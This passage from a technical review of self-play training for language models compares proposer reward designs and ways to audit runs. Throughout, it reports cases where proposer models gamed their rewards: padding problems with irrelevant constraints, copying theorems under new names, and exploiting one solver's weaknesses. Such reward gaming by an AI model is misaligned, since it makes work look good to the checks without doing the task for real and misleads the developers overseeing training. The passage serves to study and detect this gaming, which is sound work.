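| *Absolute Zero* | 17.5% | 31.2% |
| GASP | 18.3% | 33.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on the 601 problems | 18.9% | 33.1% |
| GASP and the 601 problems | 19.9% | 34.5% |

Given 20 attempts at each problem, GASP solves about five or six more of the 216 problems than *Absolute Zero*. For each of GASP's three runs, Jana and colleagues reported the saved model that did best on these same problems, which inflates GASP's score. The *Absolute Zero* figure comes from a single published model that its developers selected using a wider range of tests. This difference in selection may explain part of the gap.

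The three runs together solved 11 of the 146 goalposts at least once. Earlier methods solved none, partly because Jana and colleagues chose goalposts that those methods had failed. Comparisons with reduced versions of GASP are more informative, because the goalposts were not chosen based on those versions' failures. A version that went straight to hard variants solved 2 goalposts, and a version that could not vary the complexity of the inputs and outputs solved 4. However, the solver often solved a goalpost at one point in training and failed it at the next.

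### Rewarding a problem's structure

Another way to discourage padding is to measure a problem's structure directly. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for planning problems, such as deciding what a factory should make with limited materials. The proposer writes a story, a mathematical formulation of it, and code to find the best plan. The solver sees only the story and must write its own formulation and code. Gurobi, a standard optimization program, computes the correct value from the proposer's formulation.

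An invalid formulation earns nothing, and incorrect code cuts the proposer's reward to 30%. The rest of the reward depends mainly on five measures:

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Number of variables in use, compared with a target number | 0.25 |
| Number of distinct constraints, compared with a target number | 0.25 |
| Average number of variables per constraint, compared with a target number | 0.20 |
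| Share of variables that appear in at least two constraints | 0.15 |
| Share of constraints in the largest group connected by shared variables | 0.15 |

After each round, the target numbers move towards the typical values for problems the solver got right between 25% and 75% of the time. This ties the proposals to the solver's current level, but not to any real problems the developer wants solved.

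The last measure discourages a proposer from joining unrelated problems, but its weight is too small to stop this. A problem with half the target number of variables and constraints and perfect scores on everything else gets a total of 0.75. Putting two unrelated problems like this into one story brings both counts up to the target, which adds 0.25, and halves the connected share, which subtracts only 0.075, so the total rises to 0.925.

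Constraints that make no difference can also raise the score. In one problem from the middle of training, a planner chooses among eight resources for a city event. Two of the rules each allow at most two resources from a group that contains only two, so they exclude nothing. Another rule allows at most five resources in total, but the limit on their combined usage already makes six impossible. A fifth rule excludes only one combination, which isn't the best one. A formulation with only the usage limit would still give the correct value of 62, so the verifier would accept it even though it leaves out the other four rules. The reward penalizes repeated constraints but doesn't check whether a constraint affects the answer.

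The structural reward nevertheless seems to have helped. The solver averaged 81.6% across six sets of planning problems, compared with 76.7% when the proposer received 1 for a correct proposal and 0 for an incorrect one. When only the solver trained, the average was 75.1%. Jiang and colleagues also got better results on all six sets with their reward than with one based on the solve rate. However, the solve-rate version used a different training algorithm and compared pairs of proposals collected in advance, so the reward may not explain the difference.

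The proposer can also earn this reward for problems that are never used to train the solver. The system discarded 55.7% of the valid proposals because the solver failed all eight attempts at them. Some were probably too hard. Others may have had a story that didn't match the formulation, which the validity check can't detect because it doesn't examine the story.

### Problems that are hard for one program

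Some proposers are rewarded for how much work their problems require from a solver that never learns. In *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*, Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write planning problems in which some decisions must be whole numbers, such as whether to open a warehouse. The solver, an ordinary optimization program, first solves a relaxed version of the problem that allows fractions. It then adds constraints, called cuts, to rule out fractional answers, and divides the remaining possibilities into cases, called nodes. The number of nodes is a common measure of effort.

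In one early version, the proposer's reward depended on the gap between the relaxed answer and the true one before any cuts were added. A badly written constraint can inflate this gap. Suppose a warehouse costs 100 to open and has to ship 30 units, and a constraint says that shipments can't exceed 1,000 times the fraction of the warehouse that is open. The relaxed answer is to open 3% of the warehouse, at a cost of 3. If the constraint used 30 instead of 1,000, the relaxed answer would be to open the whole warehouse at a cost of 100, even though the real decision is the same in both cases.

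The trained proposer's problems had loose constraints of this kind, and between 67% and 95% of their variables had no upper limit. HiGHS, the program used in training, solved at most 6% of the problems without dividing them into cases. The programs SCIP and Gurobi solved between a third and more than half that way. SCIP's cuts made up for much of the looseness, and turning them off increased its node count by a median factor of 8 to 10.

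The proposer's prompt explicitly asked for constraints that link many quantities to one yes-or-no decision, and the examples left variables without upper limits, so the proposer didn't simply discover how to fool HiGHS. Replacing the loose numbers with tight ones also didn't change HiGHS's node counts on any of 1,715 problems, so the looseness alone can't explain why HiGHS had difficulty. Training also made the problems harder for the other two programs, which had solved 85% to 98% of the untrained model's problems without dividing them into cases.

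Singla and colleagues then changed the reward to depend on the gap that remains after cuts and on SCIP's node count, with smaller terms for variety and for keeping to the requested size. A gate rejects problems with unbounded variables, constraints that link many quantities to one decision, or numbers of very different sizes. The table gives median node counts for problems with 171 to 225 variables. In the network problems, the task is to divide a network into two parts so that the links between them have the greatest total weight.

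| Program | Warehouses, untrained | Warehouses, trained | Networks, untrained | Networks, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP (used in training) | 224 | 391 | 81 | 364 |
| HiGHS | 277 | 491 | 41 | 158 |
| Gurobi | 58 | 69 | 36 | 982 |

The problems became harder for all three programs, but by very different amounts. On smaller warehouse problems, SCIP's median rose from 22 nodes to 109, while Gurobi's stayed at 1. A proposer's reward, if measured by one solver's effort, can therefore rise fivefold without the typical problem becoming any harder for another solver.

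A fixed solver gives the proposer a stable measure of difficulty, but it never learns to handle a trick, so the same trick can keep earning reward. Singla and colleagues trained no model to solve these problems, so their experiment measured only difficulty. The problems could be hard for all three programs and still be of little use for training.

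## Rewarding the proposer for measured learning

A developer can train the solver on the proposed tasks, measure how much it improves on other problems, and base the proposer's reward on that improvement rather than on solve rates, votes or node counts. To save computation, some systems only estimate the improvement, and in one of them the proposer learned to exploit the estimate.

### Rewarding change in either direction

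Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, built a teacher that decided what a small neural network, the student, should practise next. The teacher didn't write tasks. It chose from a fixed list, such as adding numbers of different lengths or crossing Minecraft mazes with more and more rooms. Its reward for choosing a task was the change in the student's score since the last time the student practised it:

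r = x_now − x_last

If the score on a task goes from 0 to 0.3, then to 0.5 and 0.8, the rewards are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. They add up to the final score of 0.8, so a teacher that maximizes its total reward also maximizes the student's final scores.

However, practising one task often makes a student worse at others. A falling score gives a negative reward, so a teacher that prefers tasks with high recent rewards would avoid the ones the student is forgetting. Matiisen and colleagues therefore used the absolute value of the learning curve's slope, so that the teacher preferred tasks whose scores were changing quickly in either direction. This improved almost every version of their method on addition. In Minecraft, the automatic curriculum did about as well as one designed by hand, while a student that trained only on the final maze made no progress.

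The absolute value could also reward a teacher for making the student forget. Suppose a teacher learns to maximize the total absolute change in scores. It has the student practise a task until the score reaches 0.8, assigns something else until the score falls to 0.1, and then returns to the first task until the score is back at 0.8. The teacher receives 1.4 for each fall and recovery, even though the student ends up where it started. Signed rewards would total zero, because the −0.7 for the fall would cancel the +0.7 for the recovery.

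Forgetting on this scale does happen. *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained small agents on a maze until they solved it 80% of the time, moved them to an empty grid until their success rate on the maze fell to 10% or less, then repeated the cycle. The agents forgot and relearned the maze every time, although some took longer to forget it with each repetition.

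The researchers set that schedule themselves. No one seems to have reported a teacher that learned to cause forgetting for reward. Matiisen and colleagues' teacher was unlikely to do so, because it followed simple rules based on recent scores and didn't plan ahead. In *CURIOUS* (2018), attention to changing scores worked as intended, allowing an agent to go back to a skill it had lost while practising others. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) raises a milder concern, that an agent with many goals might spend its effort on preventing forgetting instead of learning new tasks.

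A developer can remove the incentive by keeping the sign in the reward and dealing with forgetting separately, for instance by replaying old tasks. The signed reward still has a small flaw. It reflects forgetting only when the student practises the task again, so a teacher that never returns to a task keeps the reward for a skill the student has lost. Scoring every task after each step, as Matiisen and colleagues did for addition, fixes this.

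### Training copies of the solver

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measured a language model's improvement directly. Their system, SOAR, is for problems so hard that the solver almost never earns a reward by practising them. They collected mathematics problems that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve in 128 attempts, and used half for training and half for testing. The proposer and the solver both start as copies of this model.

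In each round, the proposer writes four groups of 64 questions, along with its own answers. The system trains a copy of the solver on each group for 10 steps and then tests it on 64 of the hard training problems. The reward for a group is

R = Acc(θ′) − Acc(θ)

where Acc is accuracy on those 64 problems, θ is the solver before training on the group and θ′ is the copy afterwards. This is the definition of learning value, applied to a group of tasks instead of a single one. The system trains four copies per group and averages their results. When the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, one of the copies trained on the best group becomes the new solver, and the proposer then has to help a stronger solver to keep earning.

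The proposer never sees the hard problems, and nothing checks whether its questions are clear or its answers correct. An ambiguous question can still lead the solver to different answers, but the proposer is rewarded only if practising on that question also helps the solver with the hard problems.

The reward is coarse. Solving one more problem out of 64 raises accuracy by 1.6 points, so the threshold of 0.01 is an average gain of less than one problem. All 64 questions in a group also receive the same reward, so a useless question gets as much as the useful ones in its group.

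For comparison, Sundaram and colleagues trained other proposers by the same procedure but with a difficulty reward of 1 − s. They then had proposers of both kinds write 128 questions each, and trained new solvers on these questions and the hard training problems. The table shows the percentage of the hard test problems that a solver got right at least once in 32 attempts. MATH, HARP and OlympiadBench are collections of competition problems.

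| Training | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Plus questions from difficulty-rewarded proposers | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| Plus questions from improvement-rewarded proposers | 19.1 | 11.2 | 9.0 or 11.1 |
| Plus 128 human-written MATH questions | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |

The untrained model scores above zero because it made fresh attempts after the selection. No proposer trained on OlympiadBench, so its two figures are for one proposer whose reward came from MATH and one whose reward came from HARP. Only the HARP proposer beat the difficulty reward on OlympiadBench.

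The results for the difficulty reward varied widely. Some of its three proposers wrote very effective questions, but solvers trained on questions from one of them made little or no progress. The averages depend heavily on that one failure, since there were only four improvement-rewarded proposers on each of MATH and HARP. Even so, solvers trained on questions from the improvement-rewarded proposers had much more consistent results, which matters to a developer who can afford only one run.

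The difficulty reward rose smoothly during training while the questions became more alike. By one measure of variety, 128 questions from the untrained proposer covered the equivalent of about 35 distinct ideas. The figure was about 11 for the difficulty-rewarded proposers and 32 to 35 for the improvement-rewarded ones. A likely reason is that repetition doesn't affect a group's average difficulty, but 64 versions of one question probably teach the solver less than 64 varied questions.

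The proposers rewarded for improvement wrote useful questions, but most of their answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 36.5% of them correct, compared with 55.5% for the proposers rewarded for difficulty. The difficulty reward favours correct answers because a proposer earns nothing for a question unless the solver's answer sometimes matches its own. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that when a solver is stuck, clear and varied questions matter more than correct answers.

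This is surprising, given how much harm invalid questions did in Li and colleagues' experiment with R-Zero. The solvers in SOAR started with almost no success on their target problems, so wrong answer keys may have harmed them less. They also received a small reward for any answer in the required format, even if the answer key was wrong. But solvers that practised only on hard problems got the same format reward and improved much less, so learning the format can't explain the whole gain.

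Each SOAR run took 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, for a fairly small model. Most of that compute goes to the inner training, since every round trains 16 copies of the solver. Using more compute for direct training was not a good substitute. When Sundaram and colleagues quadrupled the number of attempts at each hard MATH problem, the score rose only from 9.6% to 12.4%. But the human-written questions did better than those from either kind of proposer in all three tests, so SOAR is most useful when no collection of suitable easier problems exists.

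### Estimating improvement from gradients

*CompassPlay* estimates a task's effect on the solver without training a copy of it. It uses gradients, which describe how a model's error changes with each of its parameters. A basic training step moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient, which lowers the error.

Let g be the gradient of the solver's error on a proposed task with a verified solution, and let g_ref be the gradient of its error on a set of reference problems. If the solver takes a small step of size η on the proposed task, its error on the reference problems falls by

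L_ref(θ) − L_ref(θ − ηg) ≈ η(g · g_ref)

The inner product g · g_ref is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two gradients. It is positive when a step that helps with the task also helps with the reference problems. The formula is a first-order estimate, so it ignores terms in η² and higher powers, which are tiny if the step is small.

The inner product also grows with the length of g, so *CompassPlay* divides by the lengths of both gradients and uses the cosine of the angle between them as the reward:

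r = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖)

The difference is easy to see with a made-up solver that has only two parameters. Suppose the reference gradient is (1, 0):

| Task | Gradient | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 3 | 0.6 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| C | (0.01, 0) | 0.01 | 1 |

The inner product is larger for task A, although most of that task's training step goes in a direction that does nothing for the reference problems. A proposer rewarded by the inner product could increase its reward by making gradients longer, for example by choosing tasks whose solutions the solver assigns very low probability. The cosine removes this incentive and is larger for task B.

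But it gives task C the same reward, even though training on C would change almost nothing. The cosine therefore measures whether a task would move the solver in a useful direction, and no longer estimates how far. *CompassPlay* gives this reward only to tasks that the solver passes in some attempts and fails in others, which probably excludes most tasks like C.

Late in training, a single run using the cosine averaged 58.3% on coding and 48.1% on mathematics, while a single run using the inner product averaged 56.0% and 45.2%. The inner-product run was ahead in mathematics until about step 160, then fell behind. This could have happened because the proposer was slowly learning to lengthen its gradients, or by chance.

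The gradients in the estimate are also computed as if the solver learned to imitate a verified solution, but it is actually trained with reinforcement learning. Computing both gradients from the reinforcement learning objective seems more faithful to that training, but it took 161 GPU-hours instead of 93 and was less accurate with equal compute. Those gradients are noisier because they come from a limited number of sampled attempts.

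### Gains over the difficulty reward

The main coding experiment uses the tasks and training method of *Absolute Zero* with a 7-billion-parameter model. The reference set is 32 mathematics problems with worked solutions. The proposer still writes only programming tasks and never sees the reference problems. The table gives averages over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Proposer's reward | Coding | Mathematics |
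|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Difficulty | 56.9% ± 0.7 | 47.7% ± 1.1 |
| Cosine | 58.4% ± 0.2 | 50.4% ± 2.9 |

The cosine reward raised the coding average by 1.5 points and the mathematics average by 2.7. The coding gain is more certain. If the runs were independent, its standard error would be about 0.4 points, compared with about 1.8 for the mathematics gain.

*CompassPlay* describes mathematics as outside the training domain. That is true of the tasks, but the reward favours programming tasks that push the solver towards the solutions of mathematics problems. The difficulty reward used no such information. The coding gain is arguably more impressive, since the reference set contained no programming problems.

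Computing the gradients lengthens each training step from 163 to 222 seconds. A full run of 200 steps took 95 GPU-hours on average with the cosine reward, compared with 71 with the difficulty reward. At 60 GPU-hours, the two methods were almost level, with coding averages of 57.2% for the cosine reward and 57.4% for the difficulty reward, and mathematics averages of 47.1% and 46.9%. By 69 GPU-hours, the cosine reward was ahead by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. The difficulty runs stopped soon after that, so it is unclear how much of the final gap would have remained with equal compute.

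*CompassPlay* also compares the cosine reward with a reimplementation of SOAR. Running SOAR for 20 rounds took 109 GPU-hours, more than all 200 steps with the cosine reward. Each SOAR round produced only two to four different reward values for 256 tasks, whereas the cosine reward gives every eligible task its own score.

The accuracy figures from this comparison are weak evidence about SOAR. The reimplemented version finished at 42.2% in coding and 33.2% in mathematics, below the untrained model on both. It ran once, for a tenth of the rounds the original allowed, and needed five changes to fit a system where the proposer and solver share a network. The comparison does show how much compute repeated training takes, since the inner runs and tests use most of it however well the method works.

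### Copying a visible reference

The theorem-proving version of *CompassPlay* uses the 3,323 target theorems Bailey and colleagues assembled, but has no separate set of reference proofs. The proposer sees a theorem the solver has already proved and writes a new theorem. The reference gradient is computed from the solver's proof of the first theorem. A theorem the solver has never proved can't serve as the reference, because there is no proof to compute the gradient from.

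The proposer can therefore easily earn a high reward by repeating the theorem with different names. The solver can then use nearly the same proof, so the two gradients point in nearly the same direction and their cosine is close to 1.

*CompassPlay* measures copying by the token overlap J between the proposer's theorem and the theorem in the prompt, which is the number of tokens that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either. By iteration 75, 96% of the proposer's eligible theorems had an overlap above 0.8. With a difficulty reward, that share fell below 1% by iteration 40. A separate check at iteration 39 standardized the names first, and 77.5% of the theorems then matched the original exactly.

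These copies are valid, have a suitable solve rate and score well on a reward designed to track learning value. The estimate is correct, since practising a copy does help the solver with the original, but the original is already in the training set.

To discourage copying, *CompassPlay* multiplies the cosine by a novelty factor:

r = cosine × (1 − J)

A copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 now gets a reward of 0.095, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 gets 0.3. With this reward, the share of theorems above the overlap threshold stayed below 0.5% from iteration 60 to 150.

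The proposer can still hide some copying by changing names, which lowers the overlap without changing the mathematics. At iteration 40, 1.5% of the theorems written under the new reward had a raw overlap above 0.8. After the names were standardized, 4.5% had an overlap of at least 0.9, compared with 2.5% under the difficulty reward. Calculating the novelty factor after standardizing the names would remove this loophole. A proposer could also lower the overlap by adding irrelevant assumptions, which would require a different check.

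Novelty alone was not a useful reward. The table shows how many more target theorems the solver had proved than under the difficulty reward, averaged over iterations 15 to 115:

| Proposer's reward | Copies at iteration 115 | Extra theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 71% | 3.1 |
| Novelty | 0% | −7.9 |
| Cosine × novelty | 0% | 13.6 |

The solver did no worse with a proposer that mostly copied than with one rewarded for difficulty. Copies may have some value. A theorem is eligible only if the solver fails some of its attempts to prove it, so copying gives the solver more practice on theorems it can't prove reliably. But all these figures come from single runs, and a difference of a few theorems out of 3,323 could easily be due to chance.

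With the full reward, the solver proved 2,010 theorems in 93 iterations, a total that took all 150 iterations with the difficulty reward. This used 2,787 GPU-hours instead of 4,652, or 40% less. In the remaining 57 iterations with the full reward, the solver proved only 21 more theorems. Progress was so slow by then that a very small lead in theorems meant a large difference in time, so another pair of runs might give quite a different percentage.

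The coding experiment needed no novelty factor, which *CompassPlay* attributes to hiding the reference problems from the proposer. This is plausible because a model can't copy text it hasn't seen. Sundaram and colleagues similarly report that, in their early experiments, a proposer given example questions often copied them. But the coding proposer had to write programs, and the reference problems were in mathematics, so it couldn't have submitted copies even if it had seen them. Repeating the theorem-proving experiment with the reference hidden from the proposer would be a cleaner test.

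A proposer that can't see the reference may write irrelevant tasks, because it doesn't know what the solver needs. In the experiments by Bailey and colleagues, showing the proposer an unproved target mattered more than using the guide. A developer could show the proposer one set of problems and calculate the reward from a hidden set on the same subjects. Copying a visible problem would then increase the reward only to the extent that it helped the solver with the hidden ones.

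Each reward reveals a little about the reference problems, even when they are hidden, so a proposer that trains long enough against the same 32 problems could drift towards tasks that help with those problems in particular. Replacing the problems from time to time would limit this drift, and a separate test set that never affects the reward would reveal it.

### Keeping a proposer away from noise

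SOAR and the coding version of *CompassPlay* depend on reference problems supplied by people. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tried to reward learning without such problems. Their proposer and solver both start untrained, with random parameters. The proposer writes programs in a minimal programming language. Each program prints a sequence of bytes, and the solver learns to predict each byte from the ones before it.

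The language can in principle express any computation, and the system doesn't reject any programs. Every string of instructions runs, because the system ignores unmatched brackets and stops programs that run too long. The reference answer is also always correct, because the solver has to predict whatever the program prints.

A difficulty reward would fail here for the same reason as with random tests. One of the language's instructions reads a random byte, so a program a few characters long can print endless noise. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding difficulty but rejected the idea because a proposer could make any output harder by inserting random bytes.

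They instead reward output that fits what the solver has recently been learning:

r = |∇L(y) · P(θ_past − θ_now)|

Here ∇L(y) is the gradient of the solver's error on the output y, and θ_now is the solver's current parameters. θ_past is its parameters from halfway back through training, so at round 1,000 the comparison is with round 500. P rescales each parameter the same way the solver's training algorithm does.

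Without the rescaling and the absolute value, this reward is a first-order estimate of how much the solver's error on y has fallen since the halfway point. Output that the solver has mastered earns little because its gradient is close to zero. Random output should also earn little, because the gradients from different random sequences are unrelated and don't add up in any one direction during training. The highest rewards go to output that the solver has started to predict better through recent training but can't yet predict well. Unlike the cosine in *CompassPlay*, this reward depends on the length of the gradient, so it distinguishes mastered output from unmastered.

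Because the reward uses an absolute value, it is also high for output on which the solver has got worse, much like the reward based on absolute slope that Matiisen and colleagues used. In principle, a proposer could again be rewarded for the solver's forgetting, though Cowsik and colleagues report no sign of this.

They compared several rewards using solvers with about a million parameters. The table shows the solver's error, in bits per byte, on real data it never trained on. Lower is better, and assigning equal probability to every possible byte gives 8.

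| Proposer's reward | Web text | C code | Speech | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with recent learning | 5.34 | 4.16 | 2.27 | 5.96 |
| Same, without the absolute value | 5.06 | 4.10 | 2.45 | 6.14 |
| Same, shuffled among programs | 5.96 | 4.79 | 2.91 | 7.14 |
| Drop in error on the output after one training step | 7.40 | 6.37 | 3.67 | 7.59 |
| No proposer, random programs | 7.75 | 7.92 | 3.93 | 7.83 |

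The reward for the actual drop in error did much worse than the estimate, although it seems more direct. One possible reason is that it measures the solver's error on the same output the solver has just trained on. A training step can slightly improve the prediction of a random sequence by memorizing part of it, which doesn't help with anything else. SOAR avoids this by testing on different problems. The drop in error from a single step is also noisy, and some of the runs with this reward failed outright, which accounts for part of the gap.

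As a control, the shuffled version gives each program another program's reward from the same round, so the reward carries no information about which programs were good. It still achieved 83% of the improvement over random programs on C code and 74% on web text, though only 37% on images. Much of the benefit therefore came from something other than the reward's accuracy, perhaps from replaying and slightly altering earlier programs.

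Cowsik and colleagues give better evidence that the proposer improved during training. They collected programs from different stages of a run and trained new solvers on the same amount of data from each collection. Solvers trained on collections that extended later into the run did better on text, audio and images. The proposer also wrote programs that printed Fibonacci and geometric sequences within 512 rounds, while a search of 164 million random programs found none.

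These models are tiny by current standards, with fewer than 25 million parameters. Training data from simple hand-designed grammars gave better results on text and code, but worse results on images, music and speech. Real data still had some influence, because Cowsik and colleagues chose their training settings based on the solver's error on web text and DNA.

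## Checking a run for gaming and testing whether the proposer helps

A rising proposer reward can mean that the tasks are getting better or that the proposer is gaming the reward. To find out which, a developer has to look at the tasks themselves and results that don't feed into the reward. The table lists six checks, starting with those a program can repeat at every checkpoint.

| Check | Warning sign | What the check cannot show |
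|---|---|---|
| Rerun accepted tasks in fresh processes | The recorded answer or verdict changes | Verdicts that are arbitrary but never change |
| Compare the solver's agreement with itself to its true accuracy | Agreement rises while accuracy stalls or falls | Whether the failed questions are ambiguous or just hard |
| Track the length and form of tasks | Tasks keep getting longer, or one construction takes over | Whether the longer tasks teach more |
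| Measure overlap with earlier tasks and with the proposer's prompt | Near-copies become more common | Old ideas in new wording |
| Read the highest-rewarded tasks alongside random ones | Flaws are more common among the highest-rewarded | Flaws that the reader misses |
| Test the solver on problems the proposer never sees | Scores stall or fall while training rewards rise | Which part of the loop is at fault |

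Reruns catch flaky tests and programs with unstable outputs. Each rerun needs a fresh process because some Python programs change their output only when Python restarts. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on a family of large models trained partly on tasks written by AI agents, describes a stricter version. When a coding task comes with a correct repair, its tests must give the expected results before and after the repair across eight reruns. But a test that fails at random one time in ten will still pass eight times in a row 43% of the time. Reruns also can't expose a verdict computed from a hash of the solver's code. Detecting that requires running the test on rewritten copies of working code, which a sound test should accept.

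The second check takes almost no extra work when a program can supply the answers, and it can give an early warning. In the leaky-gate experiment by Pu and colleagues, the gap between agreement and accuracy widened well before accuracy on new questions collapsed. Without a program, people have to check a sample. Wei, Ding and colleagues did this in *Learning What to Practice* (2026) for DiagEvo, a system similar to R-Zero. In DiagEvo, an extra model records why the solver fails, and the proposer writes questions about those weaknesses. A strong model suggested answers to 200 questions, and people corrected them. In a version without the records of past failures, the accuracy of the pseudo-labels fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. With 200 questions, each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so a sample this size can reveal a large fall but not a small one.

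A developer can track the length and form of tasks with simple counts. In theorem proving, the share of conclusions joined by "or" would have shown the proposer's collapse while the number of usable theorems was still rising. Length is harder to interpret, because difficult problems are often longer. In one DiagEvo example, a proposer without access to past failures lengthened a question by adding a story but no new conditions. A developer could have another model shorten such tasks without changing their answers. If the solver does much better on the short versions, the padding was causing much of the difficulty.

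To measure copying, a developer should standardize names before comparing texts, because a proposer can copy the mathematics and change the wording, as the renamed theorems in *CompassPlay* showed. Comparing proposals with the final test problems is also worthwhile. If the proposer has reproduced some of those problems from memory, the final test will overstate the solver's progress.

Reading tasks takes the most work, and Xiaomi has a model do part of it. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and an auditing agent receives the instructions, the tests, the correct repair and a full record of each attempt. The auditor first works out what a correct solution requires, then judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the reward. An attempt that passes but looks wrong suggests that the tests are too weak, while one that fails but looks right suggests that they are too strict.

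Both problems are common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites a finding that only 9.21% of test suites written by language models both accepted correct repairs and rejected incorrect ones, and an experiment in which a model judge detected malicious repairs with only 55.4% accuracy. People should therefore still read some of the tasks.

The final test has to stay separate from the training loop. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks the model had proposed itself, and at first measured progress with the loop's own test questions. Most of the gain disappeared when the request was phrased neutrally, because the model had adapted to the loop's wording. The researchers then built a separate exam, and training on self-proposed tasks roughly doubled the model's accuracy on it.

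### A worked audit

Suppose a developer takes the 100 highest-rewarded tasks from around step 100 of a run and 100 random tasks from the same steps. Both groups include only tasks that passed the gate, because rejected tasks in the random group would make the reward look better than it is. The developer shuffles the 200 tasks, hides their rewards and asks reviewers to mark the flawed ones. The reviewers find 30 flawed tasks in the highest-rewarded group and 6 in the random group.

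Flaws are therefore five times as common among the highest-rewarded tasks. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is about 2 to 11, so flawed tasks clearly tend to get higher rewards, but the factor of five is only a rough estimate.

The result doesn't show that the proposer has learned anything. A frozen proposer that wrote 6% of its tasks badly could produce the same numbers, because flawed tasks tend to have low solve rates. To separate the two effects, let f be the flawed share of the random tasks, and suppose a flawed task is L times as likely as a sound one to reach the highest-rewarded group. By Bayes' rule, the flawed share of that group is

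Lf / (Lf + 1 − f)

Here f is 0.06 and the flawed share is 0.30, which gives L = 6.7. The developer then repeats the audit at step 400. These are three possible results:

| Audit | Flawed, random | Flawed, highest-rewarded | L | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 6 | 30 | 6.7 | – |
| Step 400, result A | 6 | 30 | 6.7 | The reward still selects flaws, but the proposer writes no more of them |
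| Step 400, result B | 24 | 68 | 6.7 | The proposer writes more flawed tasks |
| Step 400, result C | 6 | 60 | 23.5 | The solver has mastered many sound tasks, so flawed ones stand out more |

In result B, the ratio between the groups falls from 5 to 2.8 even though the pool gets much worse, so a developer who followed only the ratio would think the problem was shrinking.

The fix for results A and C is a better gate, because the proposer's behavior hasn't changed. Result B, like the falling share of valid questions in R-Zero, could come from either learned exploitation or a move to harder tasks. Exploitation is more likely if the same flaw keeps recurring, for example if dozens of questions leave out the same convention, because honest mistakes should be of many kinds. Training a second proposer that gets no reward for flawed tasks would give stronger evidence. If flaws became just as common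 in that run, the move to harder tasks would be enough to explain them.

Samples of 100 are large enough to detect result B, since a rise from 6 to 24 is more than three standard errors, but a rise from 6 to 10 is only about one standard error. The developer would need to review about 720 random tasks at each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller rise at the usual 5% significance threshold.

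### Comparisons with an untrained proposer

An audit can show that a proposer writes sound tasks without showing that training it was worthwhile. For that, a developer needs a second run in which the proposer earns no reward. Several papers include such a comparison, but they differ in what replaces the trained proposer:

| System | Replacement for the trained proposer | Score with replacement | Score with trained proposer |
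|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero*, coding | Same network, trained only as a solver | 54.8 | 55.2 |
| *Absolute Zero*, mathematics | Same network, trained only as a solver | 36.0 | 38.4 |
| *CompassPlay*'s difficulty reward, coding | Same network, trained only as a solver | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| *CompassPlay*'s difficulty reward, mathematics | Same network, trained only as a solver | 48.0 | 47.7 |
| DiagEvo, mathematics | Separate frozen network | 68.5 | 72.3 |

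The comparison in the first four rows measures only the effect of adding a proposer reward. It doesn't test a frozen proposer, because both systems use a single network as both proposer and solver. The proposer therefore changes as the solver learns, even when it gets no reward for its tasks.

Training the proposer seems to have a small effect. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the overall average fell by 1.4 points when they stopped training the proposer, compared with 3.0 points when they replaced the examples of earlier tasks in its prompt with a fixed prompt. They write that training the proposer may not be the most critical factor for now, and suggest that the two roles may interfere with each other.

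In *CompassPlay*, the coding gain of 1.9 points comes from comparing three runs that used the difficulty reward with a single solver-only run. If single runs vary as much as those three did, the gain is a little over two standard errors, but three runs are too few to estimate the variation well. The mathematics average combines large differences in both directions, with the solver-only run 5.4 points ahead on one set of competition problems and 6.2 points behind on another. Adding the reward increased compute only from 70 to 71 GPU-hours, because the solver-only run still proposed tasks and measured their solve rates.

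DiagEvo's frozen proposer did considerably worse, but its task was harder. Its prompts described the solver's past failures, and an untrained model may be unable to turn those descriptions into good questions. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) gives a similar explanation. Its 4-billion-parameter model practises using software tools, and the proposer writes tasks with the help of a growing library of skills. Freezing the proposer lowered the overall score by 2.1 points. Much of the drop came from one test category, where the score fell by 10 points.

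In the same paper, training the proposer on solve rates from a frozen copy of the solver lowered the score by 3.0 points, so a proposer trained on outdated difficulty estimates did worse than one that didn't train at all. *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play* (2025) also reports that freezing the proposer lowered scores across models and tests, and suggests that a frozen proposer's questions stop becoming harder or more varied while the solver improves. Bailey and colleagues saw the same thing in theorem proving.

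Self-play SWE-RL instead compares full self-play with training a solver only to repair bugs from a fixed pool. The pool held valid, solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs, with duplicates removed. The repair-only solver did worse on the 1,231 problems in the paper's two tests, and Wei and colleagues conclude that the solver benefits from a supply of tasks that changes as it learns. But the comparison did not include an untrained proposer writing new bugs, so the result shows that fresh tasks help, but not whether rewarding the proposer does.

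### Selecting tasks without training the proposer

A developer can also adapt the tasks to the solver without training a proposer. Deng, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, start from a known result about training with a KL penalty. If a proposer begins with probability π₀(x) of writing task x and training reaches its optimum, the new probability is

q(x) ∝ π₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β)

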